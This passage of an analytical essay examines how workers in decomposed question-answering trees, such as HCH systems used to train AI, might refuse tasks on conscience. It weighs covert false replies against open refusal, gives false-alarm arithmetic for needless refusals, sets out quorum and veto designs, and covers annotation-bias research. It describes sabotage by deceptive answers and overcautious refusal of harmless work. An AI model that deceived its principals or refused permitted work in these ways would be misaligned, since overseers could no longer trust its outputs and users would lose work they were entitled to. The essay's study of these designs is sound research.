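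Ignorance is a more serious problem for conscience because, as the missed-deadlines example showed, a fragment often looks the same whether its purpose is good or bad. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be able to halt AI development, rightly points out that the right to refuse was never reserved for experts, and gives the jury as an example. But jurors hear the evidence from both sides before they decide, while a worker at the bottom doesn't hear it from either side.

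The designers' advantage in knowledge is also smaller than it looks. They split the task because nobody could judge it as a whole. They know how the system works and what the client asked for, but they may not know what the person reading a question knows, such as that a worker four levels down has started asking how to discourage people.

Predictability matters because designers have to estimate how the whole system will behave before they rely on it. But workers' scruples are fairly consistent, so designers can find out which questions most workers refuse and plan around those refusals. A worker who will do anything is also predictable, but that kind of predictability is especially useful to a client with bad intentions.

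*Conscientious objection to intentional killing*, an article that defends tolerance for medical objectors, concedes that an employee chose the position and can protect their integrity by resigning. This limits how far an employer must go to accommodate them. But a worker who agreed to answer short questions didn't agree to answer this particular question, and couldn't have foreseen it. Resigning on reading it would itself be a deviation, since the question would go unanswered.

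If everyone with scruples took this advice, the workforce would also change. In interviews for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI agents that stand in for managers, both managers and workers expected employers to find more compliant replacements for people who refused. One worker thought refusals would succeed only where talent was scarce, which is unlikely in a job answering short questions. And once designers have trained a model on a worker's replies, resigning doesn't withdraw that contribution.

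### Doctors who refuse

Medicine has the most developed debate about people who decline part of their job. *Do not harm* describes three positions. *Conscience absolutists* think health workers never have to act against their consciences, even to tell a patient where else to get care. *Incompatibilists* think refusing legal, professionally accepted care conflicts with the job. Most writers seem to favour a compromise, in which doctors may refuse under certain conditions.

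Savulescu (2006), in *Conscientious objection in medicine*, takes the incompatibilist side. He argues that the law, the fair use of limited resources and the patient's informed wishes should determine what care patients receive, and that people whose values would stop them from providing that care shouldn't become doctors. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tale of the Ethical Neonatologist* adds that doctors should express their values by trying to change policy and law, "not at the bedside". The equivalent for a worker would be to answer the current question and raise any objection with the designers afterwards.

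In *Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, Wicclair (2024) defends a compromise, arguing that incompatibilists haven't justified an account of doctors' duties that would rule out every refusal. The claim that workers have a duty to answer every question they are given has a similar gap. The designers may want this, but whether workers owe it to them is the point in dispute.

His compromise comes with limits. Wicclair (2019), in *Conscientious objection, moral integrity, and professional obligations*, says that accommodating a doctor's refusal shouldn't:

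- delay the patient's access to relevant information;
- delay referral and counselling;
- delay treatment that meets professional standards;
- allow discrimination;
- burden colleagues or institutions excessively;
- let doctors decide alone to withhold life-sustaining treatment against the wishes of patients or those who speak for them.

A worker in a decomposed system could easily refuse openly and stay within the limits that apply, because the system can send the question to someone else within minutes. A covert refusal exceeds those limits because it deprives the city of information.

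Sending the question to someone else may not satisfy the objector, though. Savulescu and Schuklenk (2017), in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, point out that a doctor who believes abortion is murder can't accept passing the patient to a colleague who will perform one as a compromise. By the doctor's own beliefs, they should do everything possible to prevent the abortion. The same reasoning would push a worker from open refusal towards sabotage. If the goal is to get claimants their money, a false answer protects them better than a refusal that the system gets around in ten minutes.

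A worker can resist this step without being inconsistent. They may be sure enough to refuse to write a list they think is wrong, but not sure enough to deceive the city to stop it. They may also think that other people have a right to decide, even if they decide badly. But this kind of refusal protects claimants less, and its main benefit may be to the worker's integrity.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral integrity should count. Wicclair (2017) notes in *Conscientious Objection in Healthcare and Moral Integrity* that several writers consider it among the most important reasons to accommodate objectors. Giubilini replies in *Downplaying the Role of Moral Integrity in Health Care* that if we respect integrity for its own sake, we can't keep that respect within acceptable limits. A worker who sincerely believed that nobody should receive housing benefit could demand the same respect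 for refusing to write a clearer form.

One possible limit is to judge an objection by the value behind it. *Should Physicians Be Permitted to Refuse Follow-Up Care to Patients* reports a test from Wicclair, under which that value should fit one of medicine's own core values. A doctor's refusal to treat people who bought trafficked organs might pass, because fairness is one of those values. Workers in a decomposed system have no comparable profession whose values they could use. A designer could write values for them, but a worker who refused on those grounds would then be doing the job as assigned.

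The debate also bears on redirection. *Conscientious refusal or conscientious provision* argues that one can defend a doctor's conscience-based right to refuse a service without defending a similar right to provide it, because professional duties limit both. Wicclair, by contrast, finds no convincing argument for accommodating refusers but not providers. If he is right, anyone who lets a worker refuse the question about the form needs a separate reason to forbid sending a clearer form instead. One plausible reason is that the middle worker can replace a missing answer more easily than undo an unrequested one, at least if the tree uses replies automatically.

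The comparison with medicine is weakest on who gets hurt. When a doctor refuses, the patient who asked for help usually loses out, and much of Savulescu's case depends on this. The worker who refuses to answer the appeal-form question disappoints the city to protect claimants, who never asked the worker for anything. The comparison is much closer when the question comes from someone who needs the answer, such as a claimant asking how to appeal.

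A doctor also examines the patient and knows what the procedure does, whereas the worker may misunderstand the question completely.

### Twenty needless stoppages

Whether refusals do good overall depends partly on how often workers are mistaken. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 is harmful, and that workers refuse half of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million tasks, 1,000 are harmful and workers refuse 500 of them. They also refuse 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless tasks. Only 500 of the 10,490 refusals, about 1 in 21, are right.

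Workers stop about 20 harmless tasks for each harmful one. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if the harm averted by stopping one harmful task outweighs about 20 needless stoppages. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful tasks that workers refuse and *f* the share of harmless tasks that they refuse, the harm averted must outweigh (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps*) needless stoppages.

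The result depends heavily on *f*. Here it changes while the other two figures stay the same:

| Harmless tasks refused | Needless refusals per million tasks | Share of refusals that are right | Needless stoppages per harmful task stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1 in 101 | 100 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 1 in 21 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 in 6 | 0.2 |

By contrast, if workers recognised every harmful task instead of half, the 20 would fall only to 10. With these figures, designers who want useful refusals should therefore worry more about false alarms than missed cases. Telling workers what a question is for might greatly reduce false alarms, if the workers can believe what they read.

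The reasoning so far assumes that a refusal stops the task. If the system instead passes the question to another worker and only one correct refusal in ten prevents the harm, refusing is justified only if the harm is at least as bad as about 200 needless refusals. But each needless refusal then does much less damage, because another worker supplies the answer ten minutes later. For the housing project, 200 ten-minute delays might be acceptable if they led to an appeal form that people can complete. The same delays could do serious harm if the harmless questions came from a hospital in an emergency.

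False alarms would also affect some clients more than others. Workers would rarely refuse to count appeals, but they might often refuse to list confusing wordings for a charity that wanted to campaign against them. Needless refusals could therefore do the most damage to clients trying to prevent the harm that worried the workers.

The city and the worker may also disagree about how to measure the harm. In money alone, the city saves what the claimants lose. Counting this as a harm requires thinking it matters that the claimants are owed the money or need it more, and calculating refusal rates cannot settle whether it does.

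An individual worker can do better than the average by looking for more evidence. With the original figures, a worker is 50 times as likely to balk at a harmful task as at a harmless one. The odds that a task is harmful start at 1 to 999, so after the worker balks they are about 1 to 20. If the worker then finds a second piece of evidence that is 50 times as likely when the task is harmful as when it is harmless, the odds rise to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of harm, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent. A worker who can ask a question before refusing should usually do so.

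The figures look different for a wrong as rare and as serious as a coup. Suppose that 1 task in a billion contributes to one, and that workers still refuse half of such tasks and 1% of the rest. There would be about 20 million needless refusals for each correct one. If each costs $10, the total is $200 million, which is small compared with the harm of losing a democracy. An organisation might therefore want its workers to feel free to refuse, if it believed that they could recognise such a task and that refusing would help to prevent the coup. Both assumptions are doubtful when the task is split into small pieces. A worker inclined to refuse would also know that the chance of being right was about 1 in 20 million, and could reasonably decide to do the task.

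## How many objectors should it take to stop a task?

Designers who want refusals to count must choose a *quorum*, the number of objectors required to stop a task. A *veto* is a quorum of one, while majority rule requires more than half of the people asked to object. The arithmetic is much like that of voting to remove faulty answers, except that here designers want some of the dissenters to win.

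### Thirty-one vetoes

Suppose each of the 31 workers in the housing project objects by mistake to 1% of harmless questions, independently of the others, and any objection stops the project. A harmless project goes ahead only if none of the 31 workers objects, which has a probability of 0.99³¹, or about 73%. Mistaken objections therefore stop about 27% of the city's harmless projects.

Requiring more objectors from anywhere in the tree quickly reduces this figure. Needless stoppages fall to 3.8% with a quorum of two and to 0.4% with a quorum of three. A majority of the 31 would practically never stop a harmless project.

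A quorum of two across the tree would rarely stop a harmful project either, because the workers read different questions. Suppose only the question about confusing wordings is harmful, and the worker who receives it notices the harm half the time. The quorum would then stop the project only about 15% of the time, and only when another worker had mistakenly objected to a different question. The other workers' silence is not evidence about the appeal form, since they were never asked about it.

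### Several people per question

It makes more sense to count objections among people who read the same question. Suppose three people read each question, which takes 93 people in all. If each person objects independently with probability *x*, the chance that at least one of the three objects is 1 − (1 − *x*)³, and the chance that at least two do is 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³.

For a harmless question, the probability *x* that a worker objects is 0.01. A majority of three workers wrongly objects with probability 0.000298, so a project with 31 such questions stops needlessly about 0.9% of the time (1 − 0.999702³¹). If any one of the three can stop the project, it stops needlessly about 61% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹³).

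For a harmful question, *x* is the chance that any one person notices the harm. If *x* is 0.5, requiring two of three people to object catches 3 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125, or 50%, of harmful questions, while requiring only one catches 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If *x* is 0.3, the two rules catch 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%, and 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, respectively.

| Objectors needed per question | People | Harmless projects stopped | Harmful questions caught, if each person notices half | Harmful questions caught, if each person notices 30% |
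|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 31 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 93 | 61% | 87.5% | 65.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 93 | 0.9% | 50% | 21.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 155 | 3.0% | 81.3% | 47.2% |

Requiring two objectors out of three nearly eliminates needless stoppages, but it catches no more harm than one worker would, and less when the harm is hard to see. Requiring two out of five looks better. It stops about 2 more harmless projects in 100 than two out of three does, and catches 31 more harmful questions in 100 if each worker notices half of them. Letting any one of three workers stop the task would catch only 6 more harmful questions in 100 than two out of five, and would stop another 58 harmless projects in 100. That could still be worthwhile if a correct refusal prevents something terrible.

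Larger trees need larger panels to avoid needless stoppages. In the tree with 12,207,031 workers, panels of three that decided by majority would wrongly object to about 3,600 questions per run. If each question had fifteen readers and seven had to object, the chance of needlessly stopping a run would be about 0.07%, but the panels would require 183 million people. They would catch 70% of harmful questions if each reader noticed half of them, but only 13% if each noticed 30%.

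### When a bigger majority helps

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet explained why a majority can be right more often than its individual members. His *jury theorem* covers voters who choose independently between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty, but if each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

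Workers who wrongly object to 1% of harmless questions and notice 30% of harmful ones are usually right about harmless questions but usually miss harmful ones. If it takes a majority to stop a task, adding workers therefore lets more harmless questions through but catches fewer harmful ones. One worker catches 30% of harmful questions, a majority vote of three catches 21.6%, and a majority vote of five catches 16.3%.

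Designers can avoid this by setting the share of objectors needed to stop a project between 1% and 30%. For example, if 100 people read each question and ten objections stopped the project, this rule would catch nearly every harmful question and stop about two harmless projects in a million.

A low quorum works because one objection is strong evidence. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) discusses Nitzan and Paroush's result that the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. We can weigh objections and silence in a similar way. If workers object to 30% of harmful questions and 1% of harmless ones, an objection is 30 times as likely when the question is harmful (0.3/0.01), while silence is only about 1.4 times as likely when it is harmless (0.99/0.7). It therefore takes about ten silent colleagues to cancel out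 one objector.

The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, which the same paper calls the only "truly restrictive" assumption in the standard setting. A hundred people who work for the same city and read the same newspapers may make many of the same mistakes, so their judgments may provide only as much evidence as those of a far smaller group of independent workers.

### The most worried worker decides

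If one objector can stop a task, the decision rests with whoever thinks worst of it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a closely related problem. Suppose *N* scientists can each publish a dangerous discovery, and all of them care only about the common good. The true value of publishing is *V*, and each scientist estimates it as *V* plus an independent random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. If *V* is negative, nobody should publish, but the probability that at least one scientist overestimates *V* enough to publish is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, which grows with *N*. Bostrom et al. call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

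They point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse. If a project has a positive value *V*, the chance that at least one person underestimates it enough to veto it is 1 − (1 − *F*(−*V*))ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is also 1. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, one person would wrongly veto the project 16% of the time, at least one of four would about half the time, and at least one of 31 would 99.5% of the time. Our 1% error rate corresponds to a project with a value of about 2.3.

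People who hold a veto can allow for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than their own estimate, because the winner is often the person who overestimated most. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone with a veto should estimate a project's value on the assumption that everyone else rates it more highly. In one of their examples, when two people can each start a project, each should act only if its value seems at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. By symmetry, four people with vetoes should object only to projects that look at least one standard deviation below zero.

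This is reasonable advice for a panel whose members have all read the same question. The only worker to read the appeal-form question shouldn't discount their own judgement because 30 people stayed silent about something else.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, for instance by voting and accepting the result. They consider the objection that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access presumably opposed a leak. They concede that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm historically. But they add that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting other pressures that made people too deferential.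 A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws attention to their concession about the historical record.

This last point matters for human workers because the obedience experiments suggest that people object too rarely. Suppose workers notice half of all harmful questions but speak up only a quarter of the time when something seems wrong. Requiring two of three workers to object then catches only 4% of harmful questions, while letting any one of them stop the task catches 33%. Needless stoppages under the one-objector rule also fall, from 61% to about 21%, because workers keep their mistaken objections to themselves as well. Letting one worker stop a task is therefore easier to defend where objecting takes courage. If designers made objecting easy and anonymous, they would need to require more objectors.

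### When a veto keeps people quiet

A veto may also change how people behave. In many criminal trials, the jury can convict only if all its members agree, so each juror has something like a veto. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a model in which this rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, even though people usually assume that it protects innocent defendants. In the model, a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

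When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote affects the result only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realises this may think, "If my vote matters, eleven people have found the evidence convincing, so I'm probably wrong." If enough jurors reason this way, they may convict someone several of them believe is innocent.

The same can happen with a panel of workers who each hold a veto. Suppose half of all questions are harmful, each worker judges them correctly 80% of the time, and the workers consider it equally bad to stop a harmless question and to let a harmful one through. If each of three workers objects whenever a question seems harmful, a harmful question gets past them only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

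But suppose a worker thinks the question is harmful and assumes that both colleagues honestly approved it. Their own impression favours harm by 4 to 1, and the two approvals favour safety by 16 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 that the question is harmless, so the worker keeps quiet.

If everyone always kept quiet, silence wouldn't show whether a worker had seen harm, so a worker who had seen it would have reason to object. In a panel of three, the workers reach a balance when each one who sees harm keeps quiet about 29% of the time. Each worker then approves a harmful question with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.29, or about 0.43, and all three approve it about 8% of the time. In a panel of twelve, the balance comes when each worker who sees harm keeps quiet 81% of the time, and a harmful question gets through about 14% of the time. Both panels stop about 37% of harmless questions.

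Few workers would do this calculation, but many might think that someone else would have spoken up if the question were so bad. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* supports the unanimity rule when jurors can talk to each other and a trial can end without a verdict. Workers who could talk wouldn't need to guess what a colleague's silence meant. The designers could also give a disputed question to a new panel, as a court can hold a new trial.

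### A panel of copies

In HCH, the three people on a panel would be copies of one person and would share a conscience. If they always agree, every rule in the table gives the same results as a single worker, stopping 27% of harmless projects and catching 30% or 50% of harmful questions.

Partial agreement among copies also causes many more needless stops. Suppose the three copies share one reaction half the time and react independently the other half. A majority then wrongly objects to a question with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.000298, or about 0.5%. The project stops needlessly about 15% of the time, compared with 0.9% for three independent people.

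A panel of copies can still correct lapses of attention, because one copy may notice a word that another skipped, but it can't correct an unusual moral objection, because every copy shares it. Suppose 1 person in 200 believes it is wrong to help with anything that involves gambling, and the city asks how to spend money from a lottery. If different people sat on each panel and decided by majority, this objection would block only about 1 in 13,000 questions about the lottery, but it would block all of them if HCH consisted of copies of someone who held it.

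Copies of one person also share blind spots. If the person copied in HCH had never struggled with an official form, the copies might all miss what was wrong with the appeal-form question. Choosing whom to copy therefore settles many moral questions in advance.

Designers could use a group instead of one person, so that its members could overrule each other's more unusual scruples before anyone copied the group. They could also give the copies different instructions, such as telling one to look for people who might lose out. The copies might then overlook different things, but they would still have the same values.

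### Whose objections are outvoted

Different people bring different scruples and blind spots, but a majority can still outvote the people who understand the harm best. Suppose only the 1 worker in 10 who has struggled with an appeal form can see what confusing wording would do. Requiring objections from a majority of three randomly chosen workers would stop the question only 2.8% of the time. Requiring two objections out of five would stop it 8% of the time, and requiring one out of three would stop it 27% of the time.

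Reserving one of the three seats for such a worker helps less than we might expect. Under majority rule, that person still needs a second vote, and there is only a 19% chance that at least one of the other two can see the harm. The reserved seat has much more effect if it comes with a veto, but then one person's mistakes can stop the project.

This problem already affects the people who label data for AI systems. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) discusses a 2023 argument by Fleisig and colleagues that the majority may be systematically wrong about whether a statement is hateful if the group it targets is a minority of the labellers. Members of that group may recognise an insult that other labellers miss.

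Bostrom and colleagues raise the related question of who should vote. They imagine a case where two of the three people who could start something favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. It might be morally better to ask the millions. In the housing project, the people affected are the claimants, and perhaps none of the 31 workers is one.

### Following a rule or one's own view

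The meaning of an outvoted objection depends on what the designers asked the workers to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In *prescriptive* annotation, people apply a belief the designers wrote into guidelines, while in *descriptive* annotation they report their own views.

Röttger and his co-authors asked 60 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines, and a third received only a short definition of hate speech. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

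A majority vote is a sensible way to correct mistakes when workers are applying a detailed rule, because a lone objector has probably misread the rule or the question. But if workers are reporting their own moral judgment, the lone objector may not be mistaken. Designers who add an "I object" button without explaining which kind of objection they want will get both kinds and won't know how to count them. Adding a short definition of harm probably won't help much.

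Detailed guidelines would make objections more predictable without making workers' values more alike, because the decision would pass to whoever wrote the guidelines. As Röttger and colleagues note, those writers may disregard minority beliefs if they leave marginalised people out of the process. But written guidelines at least let outsiders see which belief the workers are applying and argue with it.

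### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs an AI classifier decide whose judgements it should follow. It uses 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, with five ratings per comment. The model learns to predict each rater's scores separately. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts how each member would rate a new comment, and reports the verdict of the median jury. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

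Eighteen online community moderators chose juries for this task. Compared with the original raters, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Designers could use the same method to predict how former claimants would react to the appeal-form question. But a jury of twelve still decides by majority or by average. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a community reserves four seats for the group that a post concerns, and those four would need three allies to win a majority vote. The city would also choose the jury, and it could leave out former claimants.

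Researchers have made some progress in predicting individual judgements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to predict how particular people had labelled irony, sarcasm and other features of short texts. The two best systems overall showed a language model examples of each person's earlier labels. But in the irony task, which involved 506 people, only the winning system did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The competition tested systems only on people whose labels they had already seen, and a worker who objects to one question in 10,000 would give them almost no examples of objections to learn from.

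It may help to keep every rating instead of reducing them to one answer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses. When they trained models on all the toxicity ratings, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they used majority votes. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one.

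Muhumuza and colleagues found no such benefit in posts that three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts the labellers agreed on and 58% of those they disagreed on. Training on the full spread of labels made almost no difference. A model trained to predict each labeller separately correctly classified only 55% of the disputed posts, although it was less confident in its mistakes. Its predictions were then averaged, so the majority may have outweighed the minority again. Muhumuza and colleagues didn't test a chosen jury.

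They also checked whether people had disagreed because they misread the posts. The labellers had marked the words that justified their choices. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, more than half of the marked words were the same, and in some pairs all of them were. This suggests that the labellers often saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. Two workers could likewise agree that a form is confusing but disagree about whether it is confusing enough to refuse, and asking them to reread the question wouldn't settle that.

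Muhumuza and colleagues therefore recommend changing how people label posts, such as by letting them rate harm on a scale from 1 to 5 and by recruiting labellers from the communities the posts are about. They warn that these labellers would have to read abuse directed at people like themselves, and should at least have fair pay, a free choice to take part, and mental-health support. A former claimant with a reserved seat would have an easier job, but would still spend the day reading about ways to withhold money from people like them. If the seat came with a veto, the city would also know whom to blame when a project stopped.

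## How can a worker object without corrupting the result?

An objection can count toward a quorum only if the worker declares it. Designers therefore need to give workers an honest way to object and make sure workers prefer it to lying.

A worker who wants to protect claimants might weigh a covert reply against an open objection. Let *h* be how much preventing the harm is worth to the worker, *c* the chance that a covert reply prevents it, *o* the chance that an open objection does, and *k* the pay the worker loses by objecting. Let *d* be what the worker would give up to avoid lying and the risk of getting caught. The worker will object openly if *d* > (*c* − *o*)*h* + *k*.

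Suppose preventing the harm is worth $100 to the worker, a covert reply works 60% of the time, and the task pays $2.50. If the system doesn't pay for refusals and keeps asking other people until it gets an answer, an open objection will rarely prevent the harm (*o* is close to zero), so the worker will object openly only if they value honesty at more than $62.50. If a panel upholds half of all objections and the worker keeps the $2.50, the threshold falls to $10. Few people put a dollar value on their honesty, but the formula shows what designers can change. They can make objections more effective, pay workers who object, or make covert replies less likely to work, for example by asking a second person.

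### Declining with a reason

The simplest design lets a worker reply "I decline." The middle worker then receives either a list of wordings or a notice that there is no list, and can't mistake the notice for a finding.

Some defenders of HCH have proposed a similar reply. The person HCH copies would follow a rulebook and respond to certain kinds of question, such as political ones, with "unable to safely answer this question". This reply isn't a deviation, because the rulebook calls for it. It also protects the worker from a dangerous question, whereas a conscientious refusal protects other people from the answer. One critic asked whether such a system would have to give up on moral and social progress, which seems inescapably political. The proposer thought so, but hoped a later system could help with it. Workers who decide case by case could answer most political questions and decline only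 a few.

A bare refusal doesn't show whether the worker found the question morally wrong, too difficult or badly written. Adding a reason helps, but a worker who can write anything can also send a stirring argument up the tree. Designers could instead offer a short list of reasons, such as "would hurt people", "probably illegal", "can't tell what this is for" and "don't know how". The worker could also write a longer explanation that goes only to the designers, who would learn which questions trouble people and why.

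Lazy workers could abuse the option to refuse if refusals paid as well as answers. If refusals paid nothing, workers would lose money by following their consciences. One compromise is to pay for refusals up to a limit of, say, 1 question in 100. A worker who objects to 1 question in 10,000 would almost never reach the limit, but a worker avoiding difficult questions soon would.

The middle worker might also leave the gap out of their summary, from carelessness or embarrassment. To prevent this, the software could attach a count of declined questions to every answer that depends on them.

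### Answering with a flag

A worker with doubts can do the task and attach a warning. For example, the worker who counts missed deadlines could send the figure and add, "Please don't use this to argue for a shorter deadline." The middle worker gets a usable number, and designers find out about doubts that weren't strong enough for a refusal.

Flags are less useful for the question about the form, because a list of confusing wordings works just as well with a warning attached, so a worker who is sure the list would hurt people still has a reason to lie.

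Flags also take so little effort that cautious workers may add them to protect themselves. If each of the 31 workers flags 5% of harmless questions, about 80% of harmless projects will carry at least one flag (1 − 0.95³¹). Readers of the reports will soon ignore the flags.

### Passing the question to someone else

The system can give a declined question to another worker. The middle worker then receives an ordinary answer ten minutes late, and may never learn that anyone objected. This works well for unusual scruples. A worker who won't help with anything involving gambling can leave the lottery question to the next worker, who will almost certainly answer it.

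One objection is that this procedure selects the least scrupulous workers. Suppose 90% of workers would refuse a question. If the system keeps reassigning it, it will need ten people on average to get an answer, and the nine refusals will only have caused a delay of an hour and a half. If the answer then becomes a training example, the model will learn how to handle such questions only from the 10% of workers who were willing to answer.

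This is a serious problem if the system doesn't record refusals, but designers can make it do so. Suppose 1 question in 1,000 is harmful, and workers independently object to 30% of harmful questions and 1% of harmless ones. One objection raises the probability that a question is harmful from 0.1% to about 3%, and a second raises it to about 47%. If a third worker then answers without complaint, the probability falls only to about 39%. So getting an answer isn't enough reason to disregard the earlier objections. The system could, for instance, allow one replacement worker and send the question to a panel if that person also refuses.

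Designers also have to decide whether to show the replacement the first worker's reason for objecting. Showing it makes the second opinion less independent, but if they hide it, the replacement may miss a harm that someone has already noticed. They could let the replacement answer first, then show the reason and offer a chance to withdraw the answer.

Without a limit on replacements, this design gives workers the strongest reason to deviate covertly, because an open refusal changes so little.

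### Asking the author or a panel

Before refusing, a worker could ask the author what the list is for, as a corrigible assistant would. The middle worker receives this query instead of an answer and can reply in one line. Designers learn from these queries which questions are easy to misread. This is probably the easiest way to prevent needless refusals, but it gives little protection against a dishonest author.

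A panel can see more of the project than the worker did, and its members don't need the list for their own work. It could tell the middle worker that someone else will answer the question, that nobody will, or that workers will answer a changed version. The panel would say what it had changed, unlike a worker who covertly reinterprets a question.

Panels take a lot of time in a large system. In the tree with 12,207,031 workers, sending 1 question in 10,000 to a panel would produce about 1,221 referrals per run. If each referral takes three people ten minutes each, the panel would need about 610 hours of work in total. Panelists could save time by applying earlier rulings to similar questions, and those rulings would gradually become a rulebook based on real cases.

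Workers could abuse referral by sending everything to the panel to slow down a project they dislike. The client could abuse it by choosing panel members who rarely uphold an objection. Once workers noticed this, they would have little reason to use the panel, and some would go back to covert replies.

### Stopping the line

On Toyota's production lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull the andon cord to call a team leader. If the worker and leader fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops until they have dealt with it. A worker can therefore pull the cord over a small doubt without immediately stopping the line.

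A decomposed system could work in much the same way. When one worker objects, the other 30 carry on, but the system holds back the final answer until someone settles the objection, so designers learn about the problem quickly. The middle worker sees that the question is on hold.

This design gives workers less reason to lie than the other designs do, since nothing reaches the city until someone has considered their objection. However, an objector may still suffer for it if colleagues can see who is holding everyone up. A single saboteur could also delay a project repeatedly. In the larger tree, with about 1,221 objections per run, designers would probably have to let workers halt the work only for the most serious kinds of harm.

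The comparison with Toyota has a limit. People can usually agree that a bolt is loose once someone points at it, but a team leader could study the question about the appeal form and honestly see nothing wrong.

### One refusal, from the bottom to the top

Suppose the housing project combines several of these designs. The worker at the bottom declines the question about the appeal form and selects "would hurt people" from the list of reasons. The middle worker receives the other four answers with a notice of the refusal and the reason for it, and the system prompts the middle worker to explain why they wanted the fifth answer.

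If the middle worker wants to warn the city, they say so and decline to answer. Another worker then answers a new version of the question, which explains that the city wants to remove confusing wording. The final report advises the city to remove double negatives and move the deadline out of the footnote. The refusal delays the project by perhaps twenty minutes.

If the middle worker did want a harder form, a second worker also refuses and a panel upholds their objection. The middle worker writes a summary from the four remaining answers, and the software adds that one question went unanswered and why. The worker at the top combines this with the reports on rents, eligibility checks, fraud and office costs. The city reads that appeals cost so much because many of them succeed. It also reads that workers objected that making appeals harder would hurt people, so the project didn't look for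 ways to do it. The council can still hire a consultant to write a harder form, but it will know about the objection.

If the worker covertly rewords the reply, the city reads that worked examples put claimants off. If it wants fewer appeals, it adds the examples, more people complete the form, and officials don't understand why the city isn't saving money. This may protect claimants better than an open refusal, at least for a year or two. But if officials discover the lie, they will have to question the other 30 replies too. Rechecking all 31 at ten minutes each would take about five hours. After an open refusal, officials can still use the other 30 replies and know which one is missing.

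### When Google's raters could no longer skip

Companies that buy data work already use some of these designs. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a change, reported by TechCrunch in December 2024, to the guidelines for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rate the answers of Google's Gemini models. Previously, they were supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. According to the report, under the new guidelines they instead had to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

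Google replaced raters' option to skip a prompt with an instruction to answer it and attach a flag. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. The old rule was about expertise rather than conscience, but it may also have let raters quietly avoid prompts that troubled them.

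*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives some idea of how such options work in practice. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Employers had asked 70% of them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. A contractor on Google projects recalled that people could ask for a transfer, but that it "was seen as not a good thing to do". Another worker feared having no other tasks after opting out.

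The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted those with complaints. Still, it shows how easily workers can lose money by objecting. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid while waiting for tasks. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because the time limit was too short, so a company that only counts skipped tasks couldn't tell whether workers skipped them out of conscience or for lack of time.

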